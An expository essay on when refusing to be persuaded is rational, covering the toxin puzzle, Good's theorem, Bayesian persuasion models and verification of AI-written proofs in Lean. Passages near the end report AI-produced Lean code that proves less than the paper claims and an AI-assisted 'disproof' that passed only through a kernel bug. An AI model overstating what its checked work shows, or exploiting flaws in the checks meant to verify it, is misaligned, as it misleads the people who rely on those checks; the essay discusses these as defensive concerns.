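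Fantl thinks that a person who knows an argument is misleading often shouldn't discuss it even with a closed mind, because admitting that nothing will change his mind will probably put the other person off, and hiding it is deceptive. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a friend who has lost his job, spent months stuck at home, and begun to repeat QAnon conspiracy theories. She can ask how he came to these ideas and try to make him feel less defensive, with no intention of adopting them. She needn't keep announcing that, just as people don't tell an angry friend everything they think about the anger. Fantl agrees that this can work but thinks it takes unusual charisma. He also thinks that not telling the friend matters more than McCormick allows, because the friend might reasonably refuse to talk to someone who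 has no interest in learning from him.

### The toxin puzzle

Beddor thinks the man with the wedding can't rationally resolve to disregard the letter. His reason comes from a puzzle the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending, at midnight tonight, to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day. The billionaire pays in the morning if they had the intention, whether or not they later drink the toxin. By the afternoon they will have no reason to drink it, and they know this tonight, so it seems they can't rationally form the intention.

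Beddor concludes that it is irrational to intend to do something one knows will be irrational when the time comes. The man knows today that if a strong letter arrived, ignoring it would be irrational. So he can't rationally intend to ignore it, even though he knows today that the letter would be misleading.

Drinking the toxin achieves nothing, whereas ignoring a misleading letter would preserve a true belief. Beddor therefore changes the story so that the billionaire pays for the drinking itself, but first erases the person's memory of the offer. The person will then find a vial on the doorstep and see no reason to drink it. Beddor thinks they still can't rationally intend to drink it, though this is less clear than in the original case.

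His principle covers only bare intentions. He allows that a person might reasonably hire a hypnotist to make them drink, which is why the billionaire's terms forbid it. So the principle doesn't count against Ulysses's ropes, though it does count against the woman who decided before dinner that nothing her brother-in-law said would change her opinion, provided that what he says is real evidence. If he could argue equally well for a good scheme and a bad one, his arguments have a likelihood ratio of 1, and by Bayes' rule she should keep her opinion. Beddor's objection doesn't apply to epistemic learned helplessness for the same reason.

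The toxin puzzle also doesn't explain what is wrong with having the letter burned, since the man will never be in the position of irrationally ignoring it. Beddor uses a theorem about the value of evidence to explain that.

### Good's theorem, and how it breaks

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that looking at free evidence before making a decision never lowers a rational person's expected payoff. Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another forerunner in a paper by Hosiasson from 1931. The idea behind the proof is that someone who looks can pick the best act for each possible result, while someone who doesn't must pick one act for all of them:

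average, over the possible results, of the best act's expected payoff given each result ≥ expected payoff of the best single act

The two sides are equal if the same act is best whatever the result.

Suppose a buyer is 70% sure that a house is dry. If he decides now, he will say "dry" and have a 70% chance of being right. A free damp test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the house is dry or damp. A dry result would raise his confidence that the house is dry to 90%, and a damp result would lower it to 37% and change his mind. He would agree with the test either way, so he would be right 80% of the time. If the test were only 60% accurate, a damp result would leave him 61% sure that the house was dry. He would still say "dry" and be right 70% of the time, so the test would do him no harm.

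Now suppose that a damp-proofing salesman visits him and that this salesman calls 60% of houses damp, whatever their condition. A buyer who understood this would ignore the salesman, but this one trusts him as much as the test and concludes that the house is damp whenever the salesman says so. He is right if the house is dry and the salesman says it is (0.7 × 0.4, or 28%) or if it is damp and the salesman says it is (0.3 × 0.6, or 18%), for a total of 46%. If he had refused to see the salesman, he would have been right 70% of the time, which is 24 percentage points higher.

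| What the buyer hears | Right if he weighs it correctly | Right if he believes it | Right if he never listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test that is 80% accurate | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| A test that is 60% accurate | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| The salesman | 70% | 46% | 70% |

Good's theorem applies to a buyer who correctly weighs what he hears. A buyer who believes whatever he hears loses by listening to anyone less accurate than he already is. He gains 10 points if he listens to the good tester and loses 24 if he listens to the salesman. If he can't tell which one is visiting, he should keep the door shut when he thinks the chance of a salesman is above 10/34, or about 29%.

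Someone can know enough to refuse to listen but not enough to discount what he hears if he does listen, because a general suspicion beforehand is different from recognising a biased speaker during the conversation. In the conspiracy-theory experiment, participants rated the AI as about equally unbiased whichever side it argued.

Beddor accepts that avoiding evidence can be rational, as when someone who knows from experience that they believe BuzzFeed too readily doesn't read it. But he holds that it is always irrational for someone to disregard evidence they already have. His view therefore favors plugging one's ears with wax, as Odysseus's rowers did, over listening and resolving not to be moved.

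Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, also exempts people who expect to respond badly to evidence, but differs in thinking that anyone else who fears counterevidence isn't relying firmly enough on their own belief. A person who has read in the *Times* that Arsenal won, for example, should normally expect the *Guardian* to report the same result, so they have nothing to fear from reading it. That seems right about newspapers, but a person can be quite sure that a scheme is a fraud and still expect a skilled salesman to be convincing.

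In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe another way the theorem can fail. A clock has one hand, sixty possible positions and no markings, and a glance locates the hand only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so if she is betting on whether the position is odd or even, she picks even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so she would do better not to look. The example depends on a disputed account of what people learn from inexact perception. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too vague to express as exact probabilities.

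### Foreseeing one's own bad judgment

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle of reflection helps to identify the dangerous cases. In Briggs's *Distorted Reflection*, the principle is that a person's confidence in a claim now should equal the confidence they expect to have in it later. The buyer who is about to use the 80% accurate test satisfies this principle. His confidence has a 62% chance of rising to 90% and a 38% chance of falling to 37%, which averages out at the 70% he started with. If he trusts the salesman as he would the test, the average is only 58%. Someone who knew both men could predict before the visit that it would tend to make the buyer more worried about damp.

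If a person can predict which way a conversation will change their view on average, then either they already have reason to change it or they expect the conversation to distort their judgment. The prediction alone doesn't show which. A man who expects a geology course to convince him that the Earth is billions of years old should probably believe it now. A buyer who expects a salesman to convince him that his house is damp can blame distortion only if he has some reason to think the salesman would say the same about a dry house.

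Reflection faces many apparent counterexamples, and foreseen bad judgment is one of the clearest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites people who limit how much money they take to a bar. Van Fraassen discussed Ulysses, who foresees that his opinions and preferences will change in a specific way. If reflection applied without exception, Ulysses would have to believe the Sirens as soon as he expected to believe them later.

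### When a cautious person may stop looking

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that people can sometimes reasonably turn down evidence even if they would interpret it perfectly. In *Rational Faith and Justified Belief*, she describes faith in a claim as, roughly, ending the search for evidence and committing to act on the claim without further evidence. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, she considers this rational only if the person is already quite confident and the evidence they might find against the claim is sparse or unreliable.

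Her argument depends on a kind of caution that standard decision theory leaves out. A cautious person gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of a better outcome. Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a prospective business partner is honest. Signing with him is worth 10 to her if he is honest and 0 if he isn't, and walking away is worth 5. If she squares the probability that he is honest, signing now is worth 0.9² × 10, or 8.1.

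She could first get a free reference check that is right 80% of the time. A bad report would leave her 69% sure of him. Signing would then be worth only 4.8 to her, so she would walk away. If she plans to use the check, she has a 98% chance of getting at least 5 and a 72% chance of getting 10. She values that at 0.98² × 5 + 0.72² × 5, or about 7.4. So by her own standards, she does better to sign without checking. The check could give an honest man a bad report and lose her a good partner. Someone who simply maximized expected payoff would sign even after a bad report, so the check would make no difference to their decision.

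Philosophers disagree about whether this sort of caution is rational. Beddor points out that if it isn't, what the woman ought to do still follows from Good's theorem. He also notes that in 2010 Buchak held that refusing free evidence could be rational as a way of acting, but not as a way of forming beliefs.

Faith also has to last after the decision. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, argues that lasting faith helps people complete long, risky projects that they would otherwise abandon when the evidence temporarily turned against them. The commitment is to act on the claim, so if the woman hears something damaging about her partner a year later, she can become less sure of him and still keep to the contract.

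## Announcing a standard of proof before the persuader speaks

Good's theorem about free evidence assumes that the evidence doesn't depend on how it will be used. A damp test on a house, for example, gives the same reading whatever the buyer plans to do with it. But a persuader chooses what evidence to produce, and he can stop once he has enough to get his way. Even someone who reasons flawlessly therefore has a motive to bind herself, because announcing in advance that she will refuse weak evidence may lead him to produce more.

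Economists study this with a model called Bayesian persuasion, which Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their example has a prosecutor trying to convince a judge. *Resisting Persuasion* (Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris, 2017) retells it with a regulator and lobbyists.

### The regulator and the lobbyists

The regulator must decide whether an industry keeps a tax break. She wants to keep it only if the firms would otherwise move abroad, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that they would. She scores 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. The lobbyists score 1 whenever the tax break survives. With no evidence, she would revoke it and have a 70% chance of being right.

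The lobbyists commission a study from an independent consultancy. They can't falsify or hide the result, but they decide what the consultants examine and how sensitive the method is. A perfect study would save the tax break 30% of the time. The lobbyists can do better with a study that always gives a warning when the firms would leave, and also gives one in three-sevenths of the cases where they would stay. In 100 cases, there would be 30 true warnings and 30 false ones. Each warning is then 50% likely to be true, which is just enough for the regulator to keep the tax break, assuming she settles ties in the lobbyists' favor. The lobbyists therefore get their way 60% of the time. The regulator is wrong in the 30 cases with false warnings, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as without the study.

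She isn't deceived, because she knows how the lobbyists designed the study and why. Bayes' rule only requires that her confidence that the firms will leave average out at the 30% she started with, and it does, with a 60% chance of ending at 50% and a 40% chance of ending at zero. The lobbyists lose nothing when a study makes her surer that the firms will stay, because she was going to revoke the tax break anyway. So she is certain whenever she refuses them, and indifferent between the two choices whenever she gives in. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that versions of both properties hold well beyond this example.

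### What a higher threshold gains

The regulator's acceptance threshold is the probability a claim must reach before she acts on it. In the example it is 50%. Suppose she can bind herself to a higher one, and call it t. Call the prior probability that the lobbyists' claim is true p, and the share of false claims that pass their study z. All true claims pass, so a claim that passes is true with probability

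p / (p + (1 − p)z)

The lobbyists want z to be as large as possible, but they need this probability to reach t. They therefore set it equal to t, which gives

z = p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

The regulator goes wrong only when a false claim passes, so she is right with probability 1 − p(1 − t)/t. With a prior of 30%, the results are:

| Threshold | False claims that pass | Lobbyists get their way | Regulator is right |
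|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.9% | 60% | 70% |
| 60% | 28.6% | 50% | 80% |
| 75% | 14.3% | 40% | 90% |
| 90% | 4.8% | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Nothing can move her | 0% | 0% | 70% |

At a threshold of 90%, she makes the right decision 96.7% of the time. She also never turns down a true claim, because lobbyists who can order any study will order one that gets every true claim through.

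The last row shows total closure. If no study could change her mind, the lobbyists would have no reason to order an informative one. She would revoke the tax break every time and be right 70% of the time, missing the 30-point gain she could get from a threshold of 100%. But she would be no worse off than if she had listened without a rule, because the lobbyists' original study would not have made her right more often.

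The drop from 100% to 70% is abrupt, and a defender can accidentally cause it by setting her threshold too high. If the best study anyone can do would leave her 95% sure, no study can meet a threshold of 99%.

The official also has to keep to her threshold when the lobbyists test it. Suppose she has announced that she must be 90% sure the firms would leave before she keeps the tax break, and the lobbyists bring a study that leaves her 60% sure. Keeping the tax break is then more likely to be right than refusing it, so she will want to give in. Lobbyists who expect this will go back to their original study. Beddor's objection to bare resolutions applies here, because the official knows in advance that keeping to the rule would look irrational when the time came. She needs something like Ulysses's ropes, such as a statute that voids approvals below the standard, or a deputy with the final say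 who dislikes tax breaks much more than she does.

The regulator's rule works only if the lobbyists know about it, whereas the ropes would have held Ulysses even if the Sirens had never noticed them. If she commits to the 90% standard in secret, the lobbyists will bring their usual study, she will refuse every warning it produces, and she will be right 70% of the time.

### Paying for the threshold

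Many real commitments leave an option open but penalize taking it. A politician who publicly promises to end a tax break can still leave it in place, but she will lose some credibility if she does. Tsakas and colleagues ask whether a defender gains by setting up such a penalty for giving in.

Suppose the regulator loses 0.8 points whenever she keeps the tax break. If she is 90% sure that the firms would leave, keeping it is worth 0.9 − 0.8, or 0.1, and revoking it is also worth 0.1. So the penalty raises her threshold to 90%, and she will be right 96.7% of the time. But she keeps the tax break a third of the time, and she loses the 0.8 points even when that is the right decision. Her expected penalty is 0.267, which brings her payoff back down to 0.7.

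The same thing happens with any fixed penalty that still leaves room for persuasion. The lobbyists always bring just enough evidence to make her indifferent between giving in and refusing, so her payoff is 0.7, the same as if she refused every time. A larger penalty makes them bring better evidence, but the penalty offsets the entire benefit to her.

She does gain if there is also a reward for holding out. If voters would give her 0.1 points of credit for keeping her promise, refusing every time would be worth 0.8, so her payoff is also 0.8, whether the penalty for breaking the promise is small or large. A fixed penalty with no reward gives her no selfish reason to make the promise, but it helps everyone else, since the public gets the right decision 96.7% of the time and doesn't bear the political penalty.

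A random penalty works better. Suppose the regulator announces that she has asked lawyers whether she may keep the tax break, and that their opinion will arrive after the lobbyists have commissioned their study but before she decides. There is an even chance that the lawyers will object. If they do, she will face a penalty of one point for keeping the tax break. Otherwise, she will face none.

The lobbyists could order their original study, which gives a warning 60% of the time. The warning would persuade her only if the lawyers didn't object, so the lobbyists would win 30% of the time. Or they could order a perfect study, which gives a warning only 30% of the time, but that warning would persuade her whatever the lawyers said. The lobbyists win equally often either way, and they would strictly prefer the perfect study if the lawyers were slightly more likely to object. With that study she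 is always right. She keeps the tax break 30% of the time and incurs the penalty in half of those cases, so the expected penalty is 0.15 and her payoff is 0.85.

This works because the lobbyists have to prepare for the worst penalty, while she bears only the average one. When the lawyers raise no objection, she gets the better evidence without a penalty. Tsakas and colleagues show that she can do even better by spreading the penalty over a range of values. In the best version, it is zero half the time and otherwise equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average penalty falls to 0.25, the lobbyists still have no reason to prefer a weaker study, and her payoff rises to 0.925.

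A regulator is unlikely to tune a lottery this finely. The general idea is more usable, because ratification votes, referendums and legal reviews all create obstacles whose size nobody knows in advance. Lobbyists must order their study before they know the lawyers' answer, or they would order one to suit it. The regulator also has to not interfere with the lawyers afterwards, which may be difficult because she chose them.

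### When evidence costs the persuader something

So far the lobbyists could order any study for free. Suppose instead that each study costs them 0.35 points, about a third of what the tax break is worth to them. At a threshold of 90% they would win only 33% of the time, so they wouldn't order a study, and the regulator would again be right only 70% of the time. Her best standard is therefore the highest one they would still try to meet, about 86%, which would make her right 95% of the time.

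Henry and Ottaviani (2019) analyze drug approval in *Research and the Approval Process*. A company pays for research and publishes the results as it goes, which gradually raises or lowers everyone's confidence in the drug. The company gives up when confidence falls too low for further research to be worth the cost. It gives up sooner if the approval standard is high, because confidence has to rise further to meet it.

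Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements. In the first, the company can apply only once, and the agency approves as soon as approving looks no worse than rejecting. In the second, the agency can always send the company back for more research. In the third, the agency announces a standard before research starts. They associate the second and third with stages in American history. After Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a toxic solvent, killed more than a hundred people, a 1938 law made companies submit safety data before selling a drug. The Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to ask for more. After the thalidomide disaster, amendments in 1962 let the agency set standards in advance.

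The announced standard is stricter than that of an agency facing a single application, but more lenient than that of an agency that can keep asking. An agency that can keep asking already has the standard it prefers, so lowering it slightly does the agency very little harm. The lower standard also keeps the company going through a run of bad results that would otherwise have made it quit, so both sides end up better off.

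If the early results are good, the agency will be tempted to break this promise and raise the standard, because the company no longer needs much encouragement. The regulator dealing with lobbyists had the opposite temptation, to give in too soon. An announced standard can protect the persuader as well as the defender, and the defender benefits from offering that protection when evidence is expensive.

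Henry and Ottaviani find that if research is expensive enough, society does best with the most lenient arrangement, in which the company applies once. Stricter standards make companies abandon too many good drugs. This calculation counts the company's profits as a benefit. An agency that cares only about patients would still rather announce a standard.

Listening also takes time and effort. In the original example, the lobbyists' study is worth nothing to the regulator, so if reading it takes even an hour, she should leave it unread. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2021) examines what happens when persuading and listening both take effort and neither side can commit to anything, as with a salesperson and a buyer who can walk out at any moment. If the buyer expects to learn little, he won't stay for a long pitch. The salesperson then has to gamble on one quick attempt,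 which isn't worth waiting for. But if the buyer expects to learn something, a salesperson who holds back gains nothing, because the buyer waits for the rest. Without commitment, when the effort required is small, the result can be anything from no persuasion, through the persuader's ideal outcome, to full disclosure, depending on what the two sides expect of each other.

### When the defender doesn't know the persuader

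A threshold of 86% was right for the regulator only because she knew what the lobbyists wanted and what a study cost them. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, consider a defender who knows neither the persuader's aims nor what evidence is available. A defender who knew both could demand the best available study and threaten to do whatever the persuader likes least if he brought anything else. The economists call this "shoot-the-agent". It works perfectly if she is right about what is available, but if the study she demands doesn't exist, she punishes the persuader whatever he brings and decides without evidence.

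One recommended defense is a quota, which fixes in advance how often the defender will take each action, so that the evidence affects only which cases receive which action. The main example is a chief executive who has to cut staff and relies on each division's manager to evaluate employees. Some managers want large teams and others want small ones, and she can't tell which kind a manager is. If she announces that she will cut 10% of every division regardless of the evaluations, they can't change the size of anyone's team. A manager who also cares about the firm then has every reason to evaluate people accurately.

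The regulator could do something similar if one trade association spoke for a hundred industries and she expected about 30 of them to be in danger of leaving. She would announce that she will keep exactly 30 tax breaks. If the association identifies the 30 industries, she gets every case right. If it has no useful information, she must choose which 30 to keep more or less at random and is right only 58% of the time, worse than the 70% she would get by revoking them all.

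Bergemann and colleagues accept that kind of loss because they judge a rule by how far, at worst, it leaves the defender below what she could have achieved had she known the persuader's aims and evidence. A defender who makes the best decision on whatever evidence she gets never misuses it, but in the worst case the persuader could have told her everything and chooses to tell her nothing. A quota draws out the best evidence, but the defender sometimes misuses it. Bergemann and colleagues prove that some quota does at least as well by this measure as any other rule, and that the same is true if the defender instead wants the highest guaranteed payoff.

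Their main result assumes that the persuader cares at least a little about the right answer, and that his bias concerns only how often the defender takes each action. These assumptions fit the division manager, and they suggest that the assumptions also fit an AI system whose training rewarded the style of its output regardless of the facts. They acknowledge that the fit is poor for some lobbyists. An association might most want tax breaks for its richest members, who may be the least likely to leave, and a quota would not stop it from naming them.

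If the persuader's aims could be anything, a quota is still the best rule, but the defender should set it for the least informative evidence she can count on getting. A regulator who can't count on any evidence should then set her quota at zero tax breaks, which is total closure. So a defender should refuse to be persuaded if she knows nothing about the persuader's aims, has no guaranteed evidence and wants to protect herself against the worst case. If she knows roughly what he wants, she loses a great deal by refusing.

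### When both sides can commit

The lobbyists did well in the original example partly because they controlled the evidence and partly because they moved first. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate these advantages in *Information Bargaining* and argue that moving first provides most of the leverage. They compare Bayesian persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can only accept or reject the offer. The regulator can reject the lobbyists' offer by ignoring their study, in which case she is right 70% of the time and they get nothing. If she can also make commitments, she can answer their offer with her own demand, for example by committing to ignore any study that wouldn't make her right at least 90% of the time.

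The table shows what the regulator and the lobbyists would be bargaining over. As the threshold rises from 50% to 100%, each percentage point of accuracy the regulator gains lowers the lobbyists' chance of winning by one point. If the lobbyists set the threshold, they win 60% of the time and she is right 70% of the time. If she sets it, they win 30% of the time and she is right 100% of the time.

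One standard way to pick a fair deal, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here a perfect study does that, leaving the lobbyists 30 points better off than if the regulator ignored them and making her 30 points more accurate. By this measure, a fair bargain gives her everything she could have asked for, because the lobbyists badly need her attention and their opening offer was worth nothing to her.

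Lin and colleagues tested their framework by having two language models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, work out how the players would behave, after checking that the models could solve standard problems of this kind. The results agreed with the theory, but they are weak evidence about human negotiators because the models had probably learned the same theory from their training data. The argument that moving first is a fragile advantage is more convincing where the two sides meet repeatedly. A regulator who sees the same lobbyists every year can ignore this year's study to get a better one next year.

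### What the defender has to know

All these results assume a defender who reasons perfectly. A defender who misjudges the source, like the buyer who trusted the damp-proofing salesman, will think a claim has met her standard when it hasn't. The models also assume that the persuader doesn't fabricate evidence. A persuader who is willing to lie can learn from an announced standard exactly what he has to fake.

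The original model also assumes that the defender knows how the persuader produced his evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow call this a strong assumption but give examples where it roughly holds. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favors the accused, and major medical journals won't consider a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone.

Without such rules, a high threshold can offer very little protection. Suppose the regulator insists on being 90% sure, and the lobbyists show her a study that always detects a real threat and gives a false warning in only one of every 21 cases where the firms would stay. That meets her standard. But suppose they secretly ran ten independent studies like this and showed her just one, picked because it gave a warning. At least one of the ten will give a false warning in 39% of the cases where the firms would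 stay. The warning she sees is therefore only 53% likely to be true, and if she takes it at face value, she will be right 73% of the time instead of 96.7%.

A perfect reasoner would allow for results that a persuader may have hidden. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a persuader who runs tests in private and reveals only the results he likes, though he can't forge any. In its example, a buyer thinks a product is equally likely to be good or bad and will buy it only if she is at least 75% sure that it is good. Suppose that after each test there is an even chance that the seller can run another. The seller then has to use a test whose good result would make the buyer 83% sure if she knew it was the only test. She discounts it to 75% because he may have hidden some failures, and she buys. He sells exactly as often as he would with open testing. Arieli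 and Stewart prove that this holds quite generally, so secrecy doesn't help the persuader or hurt a defender who discounts correctly.

But the buyer can't discount correctly without knowing how many tests the seller is likely to have run. A regulator who has no idea whether the lobbyists commissioned one study or ten can't tell whether to give their warning 90% or 53% credence.

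## Accepting only claims that can be checked

The regulator who can't tell how many studies the lobbyists ran could commission her own. If her study is as accurate as theirs, a warning from it is at least 90% likely to be true, however many failures they hid. Relying on her own study this way is an example of a verification gate, a rule that accepts a claim only after it passes a check that doesn't depend on trusting the persuader.

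Suppose a salesman tells a homeowner that a new boiler will slash her heating costs. She first restates the claim so that she can check it: in weeks of similar weather, with the thermostat at the same setting, the new boiler will use at least 20% less gas than the old one. Then she runs a check he can't influence, by trying the boiler for a week and reading the meter herself. If the boiler passes, she accepts only that it saved that much gas that week. She hasn't learned whether it will last fifteen years or whether the service contract is fair.

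If a defender accepts only claims that pass a check, the persuader's eloquence makes no difference. When a check passes 90% of true claims and 1% of false ones, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 90, regardless of who made the claim or how well they put it. But the defender misses every true claim that nobody can put in checkable form.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Accepting only claims that can be checked is useful because checking a claim often takes far less skill than discovering it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may have to try one divisor after another, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works.

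The Jacobian conjecture provided a much harder example in July 2026. It concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point in space to another point. For some of these maps, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same nonzero value everywhere, which guarantees that points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that points far apart never do either. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that he credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to it.

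The map fits on three lines. Its first coordinate is

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

At the point (0, 0, −1/4), this coordinate equals −1/4. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), it equals −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4. The other two output coordinates are zero at both points, so the map sends two different points to the same place. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes longer by hand but needs only routine algebra.

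The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was another matter. A typical polynomial of this size has 120 coefficients to adjust, while keeping the determinant constant means satisfying more than a thousand equations, so Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. (He puts the number of equations at 1,299, but his own formula gives 1,329. Nobody needs to trust him on this to check the map.)

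Experts find long proofs much harder to check. In 2004 the algebraist Mel Hochster spent about a hundred hours checking every detail of a claimed proof of the two-dimensional Jacobian conjecture. He announced that it was correct, in a message that Agol (2004) reposted as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. But Tao lists the two-dimensional case as still open, so the proof must have had a flaw that Hochster missed.

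### Questioning a stronger prover

Some claims have no short certificate like the two factors of 8,051, but a checker can still test them by questioning whoever makes them. Suppose a color-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The man holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped. The friend can always tell if the balls are different colors, but can only guess if they are the same. The chance of guessing right twenty times running is less than one in a million, so twenty correct answers give the man good evidence that the colors differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

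Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof, and they have found versions that go much further. Suppose a prover claims to know the total of a formula with 100 variables, added up over every way of setting each variable to 0 or 1. That is 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many to add. But the checker can work out the formula for any single set of values, and that turns out to be enough:

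1. The prover leaves the first variable free and adds up over the other 99. This gives a short polynomial in one variable, which he sends to the checker.
2. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 into it and confirms that the two results add up to the claimed total. A prover who lied about the total has to send a false polynomial to get past this step.
3. The checker substitutes a random number instead and asks the prover to justify the result, which is now a claim about a sum over 99 variables.
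4. They repeat this until no free variables remain, and the checker works out the formula himself at the random values.

If the formula has degree 2 in each variable, a false polynomial can match the true one at no more than two values. So a checker who picks at random from a billion numbers has at most a two in a billion chance of missing a lie in each round, and at most a one in five million chance over the whole exchange. (Both sides do the arithmetic modulo a large prime.) Adi Shamir used this technique in 1990 to prove that a checker with modest computing power can verify any answer that a computer could find with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer took.

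Both exchanges depend on questions that the prover can't predict. They also work only for claims that have an exact mathematical form, and most claims don't.

### AI-written proofs in Lean

Mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a program introduced in 2013, to check proofs. Someone writes a theorem and its proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in lecture notes titled *Lean*, point out that only the kernel has to be trustworthy. People can therefore accept a proof written by an AI system without trusting the system.

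Lean has a tool, Comparator, for checking proofs from what its documentation calls "a party trying to convince you". The defender writes out the theorem, leaves the proof blank, and lists the axioms (unproved assumptions) that a proof may use. The other side submits the same theorem with a proof. Without the list, they could assume whatever they couldn't prove. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

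In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an internal model. About 45% came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. Three of the papers without code have since turned out to have a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean catches.

But a reader who accepts a paper because it comes with Lean code may be accepting more than Lean checked. Xena counts about 38 results, out of 290 with code, where the code doesn't contain the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI never said otherwise. Readers should also separate what was checked from what wasn't in OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December 2026. The disproof needed only one space that has the topology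 of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure, and Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The accompanying papers also state that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026). A reader who accepts only checked claims would accept the disproof but not the rest until Lean has checked that too.

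The persuader must also be unable to tamper with the check, which is hard to ensure when a proof is enormous. Xena describes a check of Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which ran to 13 million lines. Anthropic asked the writer to examine the proof, and when his own computer ran out of memory, he ran the check on a far larger machine that the company lent him. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic tampered with it, but a defender who distrusted the company would want to use someone else's machine.

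The kernel can also be faulty. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug, which the developers fixed an hour after receiving a report, according to an account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Comparator didn't protect against the bug, according to Lean's release notes (2026). A separate checker didn't have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both this bug and a different one in that checker. Using two checkers makes an accidental error much less likely to get through, but it protects less against someone who has studied both.

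### Whether the statement means what it should

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement written in code, but a person has to confirm that the code means what everyone thinks it means. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 among the natural numbers and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do no harm, since nobody could prove the false statement, but a mistake that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be dangerous.

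An expert can check two lines at a glance. But the company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and the theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false. That is a sensible inference, but it isn't the kind of check this defense was supposed to provide.

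*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written by experts in Lean, favors a large effort to put mathematics into code but warns that rushing it would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library would affect every later theorem that used it.

Passing a check also doesn't explain why a claim is true. Tao reworked the Jacobian counterexample to make it less mysterious, but still has no fully satisfying geometric explanation for one crucial step. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong, explains which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not their coefficients. Nobody needs these explanations to know whether the conjecture is true, but someone who doesn't understand a result has trouble telling what else follows from it and may have to take the persuader's word for that.

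### Predictions as a check

Claims about the world rarely come with proofs, but many imply something about the future, which most persuaders can't control. If an investment adviser says that unemployment will be above 6% in December, his client can wait and look it up. The client can't check a vague claim like "the economy is heading for trouble."

One outcome is a poor test of an adviser who gives probabilities, because events with a 30% chance often happen. The usual solution is to score many forecasts together. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, squaring the difference between that number and the forecast, and averaging the results. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

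Suppose three advisers each forecast the same four events, of which the first three happen and the last doesn't:

| Forecasts | Squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.81 | 0.21 |
| 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% | 0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 40% | 0.04, 0.04, 0.04, 0.16 | 0.07 |

The adviser who said 90% every time barely beats someone who knows nothing, because his one miss lowers his score so much. The last adviser does far better, mainly because she saw that the fourth event was less likely than the others.

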